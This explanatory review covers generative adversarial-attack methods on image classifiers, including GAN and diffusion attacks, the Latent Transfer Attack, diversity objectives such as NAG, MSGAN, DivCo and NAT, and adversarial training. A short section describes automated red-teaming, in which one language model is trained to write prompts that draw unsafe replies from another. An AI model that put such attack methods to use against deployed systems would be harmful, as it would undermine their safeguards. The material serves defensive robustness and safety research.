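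Zhao and colleagues call the results natural adversarial examples and propose the distance ‖z* − I(x)‖ as a measure of robustness. On MNIST, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest (90.45% accuracy) and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network (98.71% accuracy). Accuracy and distance also rose together across 80 other networks, which suggests that a user could rank classifiers without labelled data.

The generator is not conditioned on class, so the search relies on staying close to the original in latent space to preserve the label. Fooling a better classifier requires searching further away, which makes the label more likto change. In a pilot study on 20 digits, people judged that 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. The study did not ask them which digit they saw.

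The problem is easier to see in a second experiment, on photographs of churches and towers. To change the classifier's output from "church" to "tower", the attacks sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. A classifier that then outputs "tower" may be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that large changes to the latent code can alter the true class. They reply that FGSM has the same problem when ε is large, and that accurate classifiers still need larger changes before their output changes. That is a reasonable defence of using distance to rank classifiers, but it doesn't establish how many of the images are really misclassified.

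### Generators that need no search

Searching separately for every image is slow. The alternative is to change the generator itself, so that an ordinary random code already gives an adversarial image. Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, did this by connecting the target classifier to a conditional GAN during training. The generator in this design, Adaptive GAN, receives a code, a class to draw and a wrong class t that the classifier should output. Its loss is the usual GAN loss plus a weighted attack loss,

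L_attack = average of 1[f(x′) ≠ t] · J(f(x′), t)

J is the classification loss towards t, and the factor in front is 1 while the attack is failing and 0 once it succeeds, so training stops pushing an image towards the wrong class at that point. The zero floor in AdvGAN's loss has a similar effect. Without the factor, training kept pushing successful images, and generated 1s and 7s aimed at the answer "2" grew spots at the top and bottom and began to look like 2s.

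Tsai reports success rates of 64.20% and 61.90% against the adversarially trained networks from the public MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges. The best PGD results listed are 10.38% and 52.94%. Tsai includes sample images for readers to judge but no labels from human raters, and acknowledges that some of the CIFAR-10 images are unconvincing.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, split the training into two stages. The first trains a normal conditional generator G₀. The second makes a copy, G_a, and trains it to minimise

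α · H(f(G_a(z, y)), t) + β · ‖G₀(z, y) + ρ − G_a(z, y)‖₂

H is the cross-entropy towards the wrong class t, and ρ is bounded random noise. The second term keeps each image close to the one the original generator would produce from the same code and class. AT-GAN is therefore close to a perturbation network for synthetic images, with a soft penalty on the size of the change instead of a fixed limit.

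Once trained, AT-GAN produced 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' latent search. Against one MNIST network trained on PGD attacks, Wang, He and colleagues report success rates of 91.4% for AT-GAN, 84.6% for the latent search and 5.9% for PGD. AT-GAN's digits succeeded less often when transferred to other networks. Digits made for that architecture fooled a different, undefended network 65.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for PGD. When the second network had also been trained on PGD attacks, the rates were 17.2% for AT-GAN and 4.1% for PGD.

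The paper also argues that, under ideal conditions, AT-GAN's images follow almost the same distribution as real data, but its own results rule this out. The PGD-trained network misclassified 0.9% of real digits and 91.4% of AT-GAN's. These rates would be about equal if the two sets of digits were distributed alike. The proof wrongly assumes that images that lie close together must also have similar probability densities, but two distributions can produce nearly identical images without having any image in common.

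### Attacks with diffusion models

According to *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023), GAN-based attacks tend to produce unrealistic images on large and varied collections such as ImageNet. An attacker using a diffusion model can interfere at each denoising step. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes AdvDiffuser as adding an adversarial perturbation at every step of a trained diffusion model, which requires an extra gradient computation each time. Later denoising steps can smooth out unnatural-looking changes, but they may also weaken the attack.

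Dai and colleagues argue that methods that insert PGD gradients directly into the sampling process have no theoretical justification and make images less realistic. Their method, AdvDiff, instead uses the classifier's gradients as guidance, a common way to steer a diffusion model towards images with a chosen property. They report stronger attacks and better images than earlier unrestricted methods on MNIST and ImageNet. *NatADiff* (2025) and *ScoreAdv* (2025) are later diffusion methods for making natural adversarial examples.

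*Deceptive Diffusion* removes the search, as AT-GAN did for GANs. It trains a diffusion model on images that already carry an attack, which then produces adversarial images by ordinary sampling. Classification accuracy fell in proportion to the share of attacked images in the training data. Someone who tampered with part of a training set could therefore cause its owner to build an attack generator by accident.

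DiffAttack, from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), converts an existing photograph into a latent code of a pretrained diffusion model, repeatedly adjusts the code against a surrogate classifier, and denoises the result back into a picture. Like PGD, it optimises each image separately. In the paper's comparison, five attacks descended from FGSM left easily visible noise, and DiffAttack's images looked cleaner.

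### The Latent Transfer Attack

*Latent Transfer Attack*, published in March 2026 by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), does without the diffusion process. It uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that works on compressed codes. The encoder turns a photograph x into a code, and the attack adjusts the code z to minimise

−E[ L(f(r(Dec(z))), y) ] + λ · average of max(|Dec(z) − x| − ε, 0)

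Dec is the decoder, and r is a random resizing and cropping. The first part raises the surrogate's loss L on the true label y. The second part penalises changes of more than ε to any pixel value, with ε set to 16/255.

The attack runs for 150 steps and averages the loss over four random versions of the image at each step. These versions matter because an attack that depended on exact pixel positions would fail when the decoder's 256 by 256 pixel output is resized to the 224 by 224 that most of the classifiers expect. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs its change to the code to suppress local artefacts.

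Shaar and colleagues expect latent changes to transfer well because the decoder turns them into broad, smooth alterations of the picture. Pixel-level attacks tend to produce fine texture that affects one architecture and leaves others alone. Measurements on 100 images confirmed that the new attack put more of its energy into coarse patterns than competing attacks did. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and nine classifiers, the average success rates were:

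| Surrogate | Latent Transfer Attack | Best competing attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9% | 83.4% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4% | 90.6% | 59.8% |
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 79.3% | 65.7% |

These averages include the surrogate. Without it, the ResNet-50 result falls to 88.7%, compared with 82.2% for the best competitor. The advantage came from vision transformers. On ViT-B/16, for example, the attack built on ResNet-50 succeeded on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best competitor. On the four other convolutional networks, the competing attack P2FA was stronger.

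Part of the lead may come from larger changes to the image, because the penalty discourages changes above 16/255 without forbidding them. The paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels, a measure of similarity on which higher means closer to the original. An attack that never exceeded 16/255 would score at least 24.05. The reported score corresponds to a root-mean-square change of nearly 20/255 per pixel value, which is above the 16/255 threshold.

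The variants of the attack show the same trade-off. Optimising the code with no blur, random resizing or penalty gave a success rate of 96.8% at 19.87 decibels. Adding the penalty and the blur, but not the random resizing, gave 81.9% at 23.09 decibels. That variant stayed closest to the original pictures. Its success rate was slightly below P2FA's 83.4%, even though it still exceeded the budget.

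People also noticed the changes. Eight participants judged whether single images were original or modified. They accepted as original 91.5% of clean photographs, 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of those from the Latent Transfer Attack. The study is small, as Shaar and colleagues acknowledge, but the gap of 38 percentage points between the two attacks is hard to dismiss. DiffAttack's images looked better, but they transferred much less well.

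### Do the images keep their labels?

An image can look altered and still have an obvious label. If an attack starts from a labelled photograph and changes it only modestly, the original label probably still applies. For images generated from scratch, the best evidence about labels comes from the votes that Song and colleagues collected, and it is mixed.

Against the two certified classifiers, the majority confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% and 88.8% of images. The figure was above 96% for 8s against both, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for 1s, perhaps because a 1 is a single stroke and there are few ways to make a classifier misread it without adding strokes that turn it into something else. All five workers agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the images, depending on the data set.

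Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect generated images to keep their intended labels. For a random linear function with bounded weights, the largest average change in the output grows with the number of inputs. Since a generator takes a short code as input and a classifier takes a whole image, the generator should react less to a small change in its input. If the classifier's answer stops matching the requested class, the classifier has therefore probably made the mistake. They acknowledge that this argument depends on strong assumptions, since trained networks are neither linear nor random. The result for 1s against the first certified classifier also runs counter to the argument, because the majority rejected the intended label more often than it confirmed it.

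The argument also leaves out how the images are selected. Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit in 2% of cases and a classifier misreads 1% of digits. Among 1,000 random images, about 20 will show the wrong digit and about 10 will be misread. If we keep only the images where the classifier's answer differs from the requested class, about two-thirds of them will be generator errors, even though the generator is right 98% of the time. A gradient search will find a different mixture, but it also rewards any disagreement, whichever network caused it.

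A better classifier makes fewer real errors, so images the generator drew wrongly account for a larger share of the attack's apparent successes. Even a perfect classifier would appear to fail whenever the generator drew the wrong thing. Success rates without human labels are therefore least trustworthy against robust classifiers, where these methods report their largest advantage over PGD. Adaptive GAN's 64.20% success rate on MNIST would fall to about 55% if people confirmed 85% of the labels, roughly the rate in Song and colleagues' test of a similar network, and to about 32% if they confirmed half.

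Tsai attributes poor images to the limits of the underlying GAN and expects better generators to solve the problem. Better generators would produce fewer poor images, but the attack loss favours those that remain, so the labels would still need checking. Wang, He and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues' method needs human evaluation, because an image that satisfies the auxiliary classifier may not look realistic to a person. For AT-GAN, they rely on its closeness to the original generator, on plots in which the generated digits form separate clusters by class, and on printed samples, some of which they mark as unrealistic. The plots could reveal widespread confusion between classes, but they are a poor way to count individual mistakes.

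The choice of data adds to the uncertainty. Song and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, because workers find their labels harder to judge. But Adaptive GAN's second result is on CIFAR-10, and AT-GAN's experiments include Fashion-MNIST.

### Comparing attacks that have no budget

Even with perfect labels, it would be hard to say which of these attacks is strongest. Attacks that share a pixel budget search the same set of images around each original, so a higher success rate means a better search. Without a budget, each generator defines its own set, and a higher rate may reflect a better search, a less reliable generator or larger changes. Tsai admits that comparing Adaptive GAN with attacks that have a budget is somewhat unfair, but defends the comparison as a sign that the method works against robust classifiers.

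The success rates do not always measure the same thing either. In Song and colleagues' own experiments, every image fools the classifier, and the rate reflects the human vote. The AT-GAN paper reports a rate of 82.0% for their method on an undefended digit classifier, but this rate measures how often the classifier errs.

Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget until it succeeded about as often as the latent search, then compared the images from both attacks on the two certified classifiers. Against the first, PGD needed a budget of 0.31 to reach a success rate of 86.0%, close to the latent search's 86.6%. Workers saw an attacked image next to a real one and tried to pick out the artificial one. They were right 92.9% of the time for PGD and 76.8% for the latent search (guessing would give 50%). Against the second classifier, with a PGD budget of 0.2, they were right 87.6% and 78.2% of the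 time. At similar success rates, the generated digits looked more natural than PGD's, but people could still identify them more than three-quarters of the time.

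## Why do attack generators repeat themselves, and how are they made diverse?

A latent search gets varied results from random starting codes because an image generator trained on varied pictures usually turns different codes into different images. A perturbation network that receives a latent code z along with the image x must instead learn to vary its output with z, and the fooling losses described so far do not reward this.

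### Why the latent code has no effect

Write the fooling loss of such a network as

E[ ℓ(f(x + G(x, z))) ]

The average is over images and codes, and ℓ is low when the classifier f misclassifies the attacked image. For each image, some perturbation δ* within the budget minimises ℓ, so a network that outputs that image's δ* for every code minimises the average. Varying the output with the code can at best match this, and only if the image has several equally good perturbations. A discriminator like AdvGAN's would not prevent the repetition, because it scores one image at a time and cannot detect that every code gave the same perturbation.

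In an ordinary conditional GAN, mode collapse is a failure of training. A network that turns drawings of building fronts into photographs would produce many different buildings for one drawing if it matched the real data. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the training data usually contain only one photograph per drawing, with no examples of the alternatives. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis*, add that the condition is large and structured while the random code is only a short list of numbers, so the generator tends to rely on the condition. For an attack generator, collapse is also the best solution to the problem as posed, so better optimisation will not prevent it.

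Random latent codes make attacks diverse only if the decoder's output varies with the code. The generator in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modelling* (2019) has an encoder that draws a random code from a distribution fitted to the image, and a decoder that turns the code into a perturbation. Repeated draws can then give a range of attacks, but a fooling loss alone would let the decoder produce the same perturbation whatever the code.

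Generators can also repeat themselves across images, as GAP did when it converged to simple patterns that worked on most images. This problem is separate from repetition across codes, since a network's output can vary with the code but not the image, or the reverse.

### NAG's diversity objective

*NAG* added a reward for variety to an attack generator before the two GAN papers of 2019. Its network takes ten random numbers and no image, and outputs a universal perturbation of at most ten levels per pixel value. The classifier under attack takes the place of the discriminator. For a batch of B images, the generator minimises

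−log(1 − q_c) − λ · Σ d( f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′) )

Here q_c is the probability that the classifier gives, on the attacked image, to the class it chose for the clean one. The second part compares the classifier's outputs for the same image under two different perturbations, δₙ and δₙ′. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws B codes, turns them into B perturbations and adds one to each image.
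2. It shuffles the perturbations so that every image gets a different one, and adds them to the clean images again.
3. The classifier processes the clean, attacked and shuffled batches. The clean batch supplies the original answers, the attacked batch the fooling loss, and the attacked and shuffled batches together the diversity reward.
4. Backpropagation updates the generator only.

The distance d is the cosine distance between two lists of class probabilities. Suppose a picture of a cat gets probabilities of 0 for cat, 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for fox under one perturbation. If a second perturbation gives the same list, the distance is 0. If it gives 0.1 for dog and 0.9 for fox, the distance is 0.78. NAG therefore rewards perturbations that lead to different wrong answers, regardless of how similar the perturbations look.

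Attacks trained with the reward were still strong. With λ = 1, perturbations for VGG-F, a small ImageNet classifier, changed 94.1% of its answers on average, against 93.7% for UAP, an earlier method that computes one universal perturbation at a time. On GoogLeNet the rates were 90.4% and 78.9%. Over ten steps along the line between two random codes, the perturbation's appearance changed gradually, while its fooling rate on ResNet-152 stayed between 87.3% and 88.2%.

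To measure variety, the paper counted how many of the 1,000 classes cover 95% of VGG-F's predictions on attacked images. The count was 257 for NAG and 173 for UAP. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the NAG figure averages predictions over ten perturbations, which could by itself widen the spread, and the paper does not report how many perturbations were used for UAP. The paper also does not compare NAG with the same network trained without the diversity reward, so some of the difference may come from the new fooling loss.

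### The diversity-sensitive conditional GAN

Yang and colleagues apply the reward to the generator's output directly. For one condition x and two random codes, their term is

L_z(G) = E[ min( ‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ ) ]

The numerator measures how much two outputs differ, and the denominator measures how much their latent codes differ. A collapsed generator scores zero because it gives the same output for every code. The ratio rewards change in the output per unit of movement in latent space, so nearby codes can give similar outputs as long as distant codes give clearly different ones.

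Once the diversity term reaches the cap τ, further difference between outputs does not increase it. Without the cap, a generator with unbounded outputs could increase the term indefinitely by producing larger values. Yang and colleagues drop the cap when the output has a fixed range. A perturbation network with a pixel budget has such a range, so its diversity term would need only a weight.

Training combines this term with the GAN loss and a reconstruction loss:

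min over G, max over D of L_cGAN(G, D) + β · L_rec(G) − λ · L_z(G)

L_rec is the distance between the output and the one real photograph paired with the drawing. It pulls the outputs for all codes towards that photograph, while L_z pushes them apart. The weight λ controls the strength of L_z.

Yang and colleagues give two arguments for why this should prevent collapse. The first links the term to the generator's gradient with respect to the code. Let γ(t) = t·z₂ + (1 − t)·z₁ be the straight line from z₁ to z₂. Adding up the small changes in output along that line gives the total change:

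G(x, z₂) − G(x, z₁) = ∫₀¹ ∇_z G(x, γ(t)) · (z₂ − z₁) dt

The size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes, and the size of each product cannot exceed the product of the sizes. Dividing by ‖z₂ − z₁‖ therefore gives

‖G(x, z₂) − G(x, z₁)‖ / ‖z₂ − z₁‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖∇_z G(x, γ(t))‖ dt

The right-hand side is the average gradient norm between the two codes. Averaging both sides over random pairs shows that the diversity term is a lower bound on the generator's average gradient norm in z. The bound still holds with the cap, which can only lower the left-hand side. If training raises the term to 0.5, the average gradient norm must be at least 0.5, whereas a generator that ignores the code has a gradient of zero everywhere. The bound applies only to the size of the change and does not guarantee that the change is realistic or useful.

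The second argument is about why codes collapse in groups. Suppose one training update moves the output for z₁ closer to some common image by a distance e. If the ratio in the diversity term stays below s around z₁, both before and after the update, then the output for every code within e/(4s) of z₁ also moves closer to that image, by at least e/2. With e = 0.2 and s = 0.1, this applies to every code within 0.5 of z₁. With s = 1, the guaranteed radius falls to 0.05. A generator whose output changes little with its code is therefore likely to lose variety over a wide region in a single update.

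### What variety costs

Yang and colleagues tested several weights on the task of turning labelled drawings of façades into photographs. They used two measures:

- **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. The Inception network turns each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets are in the average and spread of those features. Lower is better.
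- **Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)** compares two images through the features of a trained network. Yang and colleagues generated 20 outputs per drawing and averaged the distance over all pairs. Despite the word "similarity", higher means more different.

| Façades | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN without the term | 85.07 | 0.01 |
| BicycleGAN | 62.95 | 0.15 |
| With the term, λ = 8 | 57.20 | 0.18 |
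| With the term, λ = 20 | 191 | 0.20 |

At λ = 8, both measures improved. FID depends on variety as well as realism, because a generator that always gives one building per drawing produces a narrower set of images than the real photographs. In a separate test, human raters compared the first three methods and found none clearly the most realistic, so the drop in FID from 85.07 to 57.20 probably reflects greater variety more than greater realism. At λ = 20, LPIPS rose by only 0.02 while FID more than tripled, because the generator had run out of realistic ways to vary its output and was increasing its reward with unrealistic ones.

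BicycleGAN, the earlier method in the table, adds an encoder that must recover the code from the finished image, which is possible only if the image depends on the code. Recovering the code becomes harder as it gets longer. When the code grew from 8 numbers to 256, BicycleGAN's FID rose from 62.95 to 111.45, while the diversity-sensitive network's rose only from 57.20 to 60.79.

### MSGAN and DivCo

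Mao, Lee and colleagues arrived at almost the same term independently. Their mode-seeking GAN, MSGAN, maximises the same ratio without a cap, using the sum of absolute differences for both distances. It adds almost nothing to the training time. They also varied the weight on façades:

| Weight | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134.95 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 126.31 | 0.0155 |
| 0.5 | 88.41 | 0.0929 |
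| 1 | 92.45 | 0.1888 |
| 3 | 338.45 | 0.1393 |

At a weight of 3, training became unstable and even variety fell. The weights and scores are not comparable with those of Yang and colleagues, whose evaluation differed, but in both papers raising the weight beyond some point ruined the images.

LPIPS does not measure whether the variety resembles that of real data, so Mao and colleagues added two measures based on clusters. They sorted the real façades into 20 groups of similar images, assigned each generated image to the nearest group, and compared each group's share of the real images with its share of the generated ones. The number of statistically different bins (NDB) counts the groups whose two shares differ significantly, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the overall mismatch. MSGAN raised LPIPS about 600-fold and lowered JSD from 0.074 to 0.038, but NDB fell only from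 14.4 to 12.4, so more than half of the groups still had the wrong share.

Liu, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *DivCo*, object that MSGAN pushes every pair of images apart, even when their codes are nearly the same. Dividing the difference between the images by the distance between their codes does not prevent this. A pixel difference of 0.06 gives a ratio of 0.03 if the codes are 2 apart, but a ratio of 6 if they are 0.01 apart, so the largest reward goes to abrupt changes between neighbouring codes. The cap in the diversity-sensitive GAN would limit that reward. In practice, two random codes are rarely so close. If each code is eight numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, the usual distance is about 4.

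DivCo replaces the ratio with a contrastive loss, which compares one image with a partner that should be similar and several others that should not. For a random code z, it draws a positive code z⁺ very close to z and ten negative codes further away. It generates all twelve images and minimises

−log( exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻)) )

Here s⁺ is the feature similarity between the images from z and z⁺, and each sᵢ⁻ is the feature similarity between the image from z and one negative image. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. If the generator has collapsed, all eleven similarities are 1 and the loss is log 11, or 2.40. If the positive similarity stays at 1 and the negative similarities fall to 0, the loss is 1.54. The loss cannot fall below 0.86, which limits how much the generator can gain by driving images apart.

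In Liu and colleagues' tests on façades, MSGAN had the higher LPIPS, 0.268 against 0.253 for DivCo, but DivCo had the better FID, 75.96 against 78.32. The FID gap was larger for turning street maps into aerial photographs, with 169.97 for MSGAN and 109.54 for DivCo. For some codes, MSGAN produced similar patterns whatever map it received, so its output depended on the code but only partly on the map.

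The same failure would be harder to notice in an attack generator. A perturbation network that ignored the image would output one universal perturbation for each code. Since universal perturbations can fool a classifier on most images, the fooling loss might barely rise.

### Do different pixels mean different weaknesses?

None of these GAN results involve attacks. The diversity term is easy to apply to attacks, with G(x, z) as a perturbation, but two perturbations can differ in their pixels and still exploit the same error. The four-pixel image from the FGSM example, with gradients of 0.90, −0.20, 0.05 and −1.40 and a budget of 8/255, shows how. The absolute differences between the two codes z₁ = (0.5, −1) and z₂ = (−0.5, 0) sum to 2.

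A collapsed generator outputs the strongest perturbation, (8, −8, 8, −8) in pixel levels, for both latent codes. The two outputs are identical, so the diversity term is zero.

If the second code instead gives (8, −8, −8, −8), pixel 3 differs by 16 levels, or 0.063, and dividing by 2 gives a diversity term of 0.031. Under the linear approximation, the second perturbation raises the classifier's loss by 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the first, because the classifier hardly responds to pixel 3. Pixels 1 and 4, which cause most of the increase in loss, are the same in both perturbations.

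Flipping pixel 4 instead would give the same 0.031, but the loss would fall by 0.008 rather than rise, and the attack would fail. Because the term is the same in both cases, a generator that is also trained to fool the classifier will vary the pixels that affect the loss least.

The weight decides how far this goes. Suppose training maximises the average rise in loss over the two codes, plus λ times the diversity term. Giving a pixel opposite signs in the two perturbations costs 8/255 times the size of its gradient and earns 8/255 times λ. It therefore pays whenever λ is larger than the gradient:

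| λ | Pixels that differ | Diversity term | Rise in loss, first code | Rise in loss, second code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 2, 3 | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| 1.5 | all | 0.125 | 0.080 | −0.080 |

At λ = 1.5, the second perturbation is the exact opposite of the first and makes the classifier more accurate. This is the attack equivalent of the unrealistic façades at λ = 20. A cap would prevent this, but the generator could still produce variety the easy way. With τ = 0.03, it would flip only pixel 3.

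The example is a deliberately hard case, because a linear classifier has only one best direction of attack for each image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from random starting points and showed that real networks have more. A diversity term may lead a generator to these strong and different perturbations, but a high score on the term does not show that the generator has found them.

One remedy is to measure distance in a network's features instead of in pixels. When Yang and colleagues used pixel distance to train a network that fills in the missing centre of a face, the outputs differed mainly in overall skin colour, and LPIPS was 0.01. Switching to distance in the discriminator's features made the outputs differ in expression and identity and raised LPIPS to 0.05, while FID hardly changed. But when Mao and colleagues made the same substitution on façades, LPIPS fell from 0.189 to 0.057.

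For attacks, it is natural to measure diversity by how the classifier responds, as NAG does. In the four-pixel example, flipping pixel 3 would barely change the classifier's output, so it would add almost nothing to the measured diversity. But output distance can also mislead. Two perturbations that exploit unrelated errors would count as identical if both turn a cat into a dog, while perturbations that exploit the same error with different strengths could count as diverse. A more direct test is to train the classifier against one perturbation and see whether the other still works, which requires an experiment on the defence as well as the attack.

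### Varied attacks for transfer

*Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Kim, Hong and Yoon, 2022) presents the Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA), which uses varied perturbations to improve transfer. Seunghoon Hong also co-wrote the paper on the diversity-sensitive GAN.

Kim and colleagues argue that earlier transfer attacks are deterministic, explore too little of the loss surface, and produce perturbations that work on the surrogate but transfer poorly. ADA targets the surrogate's attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence its output. According to a master's thesis of the same title, the generator disturbs the image's features differently for each code z, so that training searches more widely and avoids poor solutions.

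This is compatible with the argument that one perturbation per image is enough, because that argument concerns the loss on the surrogate, while the attacker wants to fool the victim model. Among perturbations that fool the surrogate equally well, some will transfer better than others, and a generator that produces several during training has more chances to find them. Testing whether the variety itself improves transfer, rather than the attack on attention, would require a comparison that changes only one of the two.

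### One generator for each neuron

Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined what the generators in two feature-based attacks, LTP and BIA, disturb inside a network. Both attacks produced nearly the same circular texture on every image. Of the 512 channels (which the paper calls "neurons") in the VGG-16 layer that LTP attacks, about 424 (83%) hardly changed, a few changed moderately, and one changed a great deal.

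Nakka and Alahi then synthesised images that strongly activate the eight most disturbed neurons. These images all showed similar circular patterns, much like the texture in the attacks. The generator had in effect learned to attack one visual concept everywhere. LTP's loss may encourage this because it maximises the squared change in features, so moving one neuron by 10 counts as much as moving a hundred neurons by 1.

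NAT gives each neuron its own generator. The generator for neuron j maximises

‖ f_j(x) − f_j(x′) ‖²

where f_j is the output of that neuron alone and x′ is the attacked image. Training 512 networks in full would cost too much, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each for 15 minutes on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. They tested these early versions on a separate network, DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 in full. NAT needs no latent code or diversity term, since the variety comes from giving each network a different target.

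They tested the attacks on 41 victim networks with a budget of ten levels. The table shows the share of images whose predicted label changed:

| Victims | LTP | BIA | NAT, 1 attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 64.8% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 15.5% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% | 32.7% | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

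With one attempt, NAT uses only its top-ranked generator, so the comparison with LTP and BIA is fairly even. However, DenseNet-121 helped to choose that generator and is also one of the victim models. The columns for 10 and 40 attempts count an image as fooled if any attempt succeeds, while the older methods get one attempt each. These columns show that more attempts help, but a fair test of variety would also give LTP ten attempts, for example by training ten separate generators.

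The gains also show how much the attacks overlap. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the first generator changed 18.0% of labels and the first ten together changed 33.2%. Ten unrelated attacks that each changed only 5% of labels would together change 40%. Some of the overlap must come from the images, because almost any perturbation will change the label of a picture that the victim barely classifies correctly. Nakka and Alahi also acknowledge that some of their generators may attack similar concepts.

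The results for individual victim networks give better evidence of real differences between the generators. One of the 40 generators was the best on 23 of the 41 networks, and others were best on the remaining 18. This is what one would expect if the generators exploit errors that different networks share to different degrees.

Each network in NAT still repeats its own characteristic texture across images. The method has 40 textures where LTP had one, but adding more requires training more networks, whereas a single network with a working latent code could produce as many patterns as the user wants.

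### Test prompts for language models

The same tension arises when developers train one language model to write test prompts for another, then do safety training with the prompts that draw unsafe replies. If the reward depends only on unsafe replies, training doesn't push the first model to try other prompts once it finds one that works reliably. Developers can add a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones, but they must again choose how to measure difference. Counting shared words is like measuring pixel distance, because a paraphrase earns the reward even though it makes the same request. Comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent a text's meaning, is closer to comparing features. If either reward is set too high, the first model produces varied prompts that no longer test anything.

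## Does training a classifier against a diverse attack generator make it robust?

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, because the classifier changes at every update. Mądry and colleagues recompute them with PGD for each batch. A trained generator could supply them instead, and a varied one might expose more of the classifier's errors. In 2017, Baluja and Fischer suggested training a set of attack networks against a checkpoint of the classifier, each aimed at a randomly chosen class, and repeating this as training went on. Their attack networks took hours to train and the ImageNet classifier took weeks, so the extra training time looked acceptable.

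### The first learned attackers

Later methods alternate between training the generator and the classifier. One of the first was *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (2017), by Lee, Han and Lee. As Baytaş and Deb (2021) describe it in *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, a generator replaces the sign function in FGSM. It receives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and outputs a perturbation, which a penalty on the ℓ2 norm keeps small. Unlike the sign function, the generator can use the pattern of the whole gradient. After each generator update, the classifier trains on clean and attacked images together, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM training.

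Wang and Yu, in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), gave the generator only the image as input. A tanh function in its last layer keeps every pixel change within the perturbation budget, and a penalty on the size of the classifier's gradient stabilises training. Baytaş and Deb collected the CIFAR-10 accuracies reported in this and other papers. In those results, Wang and Yu's classifier was more accurate than a PGD-trained one on clean images (91.08% against 87.25%) and under FGSM (72.81% against 62.64%), but less accurate under ten steps of PGD (44.28% against 47.33%).

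The drop was steeper on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where accuracy fell from 91.51% under FGSM to 37.97% under ten-step PGD, both with a budget of 0.05. The generator produces each attack in one pass, so the classifier may have learned to resist single-step attacks but not iterative ones.

### A learned optimiser

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning the attack algorithm used during training, an approach known as learning to learn, or L2L. If the attack found for an image is far from the worst one, updating the classifier to resist it can make the worst case worse. The classifier and the attacker may then cycle without making progress.

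Their attacker is a convolutional network g with weights φ. It shares one loss with the classifier f, whose weights are θ:

L( f_θ(x + g_φ(input)), y )

Training adjusts φ to raise this loss and θ to lower it. Because the same φ serves every image, the attacker can learn structure that many perturbations share. The paper describes three versions:

- The naive attacker receives only the image.
- The gradient attacker receives the image and the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image.
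- The two-step attacker runs the gradient attacker once, computes a new gradient at the attacked image, and runs it again.

Like AdvGAN, the naive attacker is fully amortised, so once trained it can generate attacks without the classifier's gradient. The other two need that gradient for every attack, so they are faster than PGD only if one or two learned steps are as effective as many PGD steps.

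Jiang and colleagues report gains in both robust accuracy and speed. In the figures that Baytaş and Deb collected, the L2L classifier keeps 52.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 45.29% for the PGD-trained classifier. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 29.75% and 22.44%. The results are encouraging, but they come from Jiang and colleagues' own tests, and Croce and Hein did not attack L2L in their evaluation of defences.

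L2L did even better when combined with adversarial interpolation, a training method that moves an image's features towards those of another image and adjusts the label to match. That gain needs particular caution because, in Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a classifier trained with adversarial interpolation alone from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%.

### Why vary the attacks during training?

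An invented example shows how a generator without variety can lead to the circling that Jiang and colleagues describe. Suppose a classifier has one adjustable weight, w, and two perturbations of an image can fool it. Its loss is (1 + w)² under perturbation A and (1 − w)² under perturbation B. The most robust setting is w = 0, where both losses are 1.

If the generator outputs only A, training drives w towards −1. At w = −1, the loss is 0 under A and 4 under B, so the generator eventually learns to output B. This drives w towards +1, and the cycle starts again. If the generator outputs A and B equally often, the average loss is 1 + w², which is lowest at w = 0.

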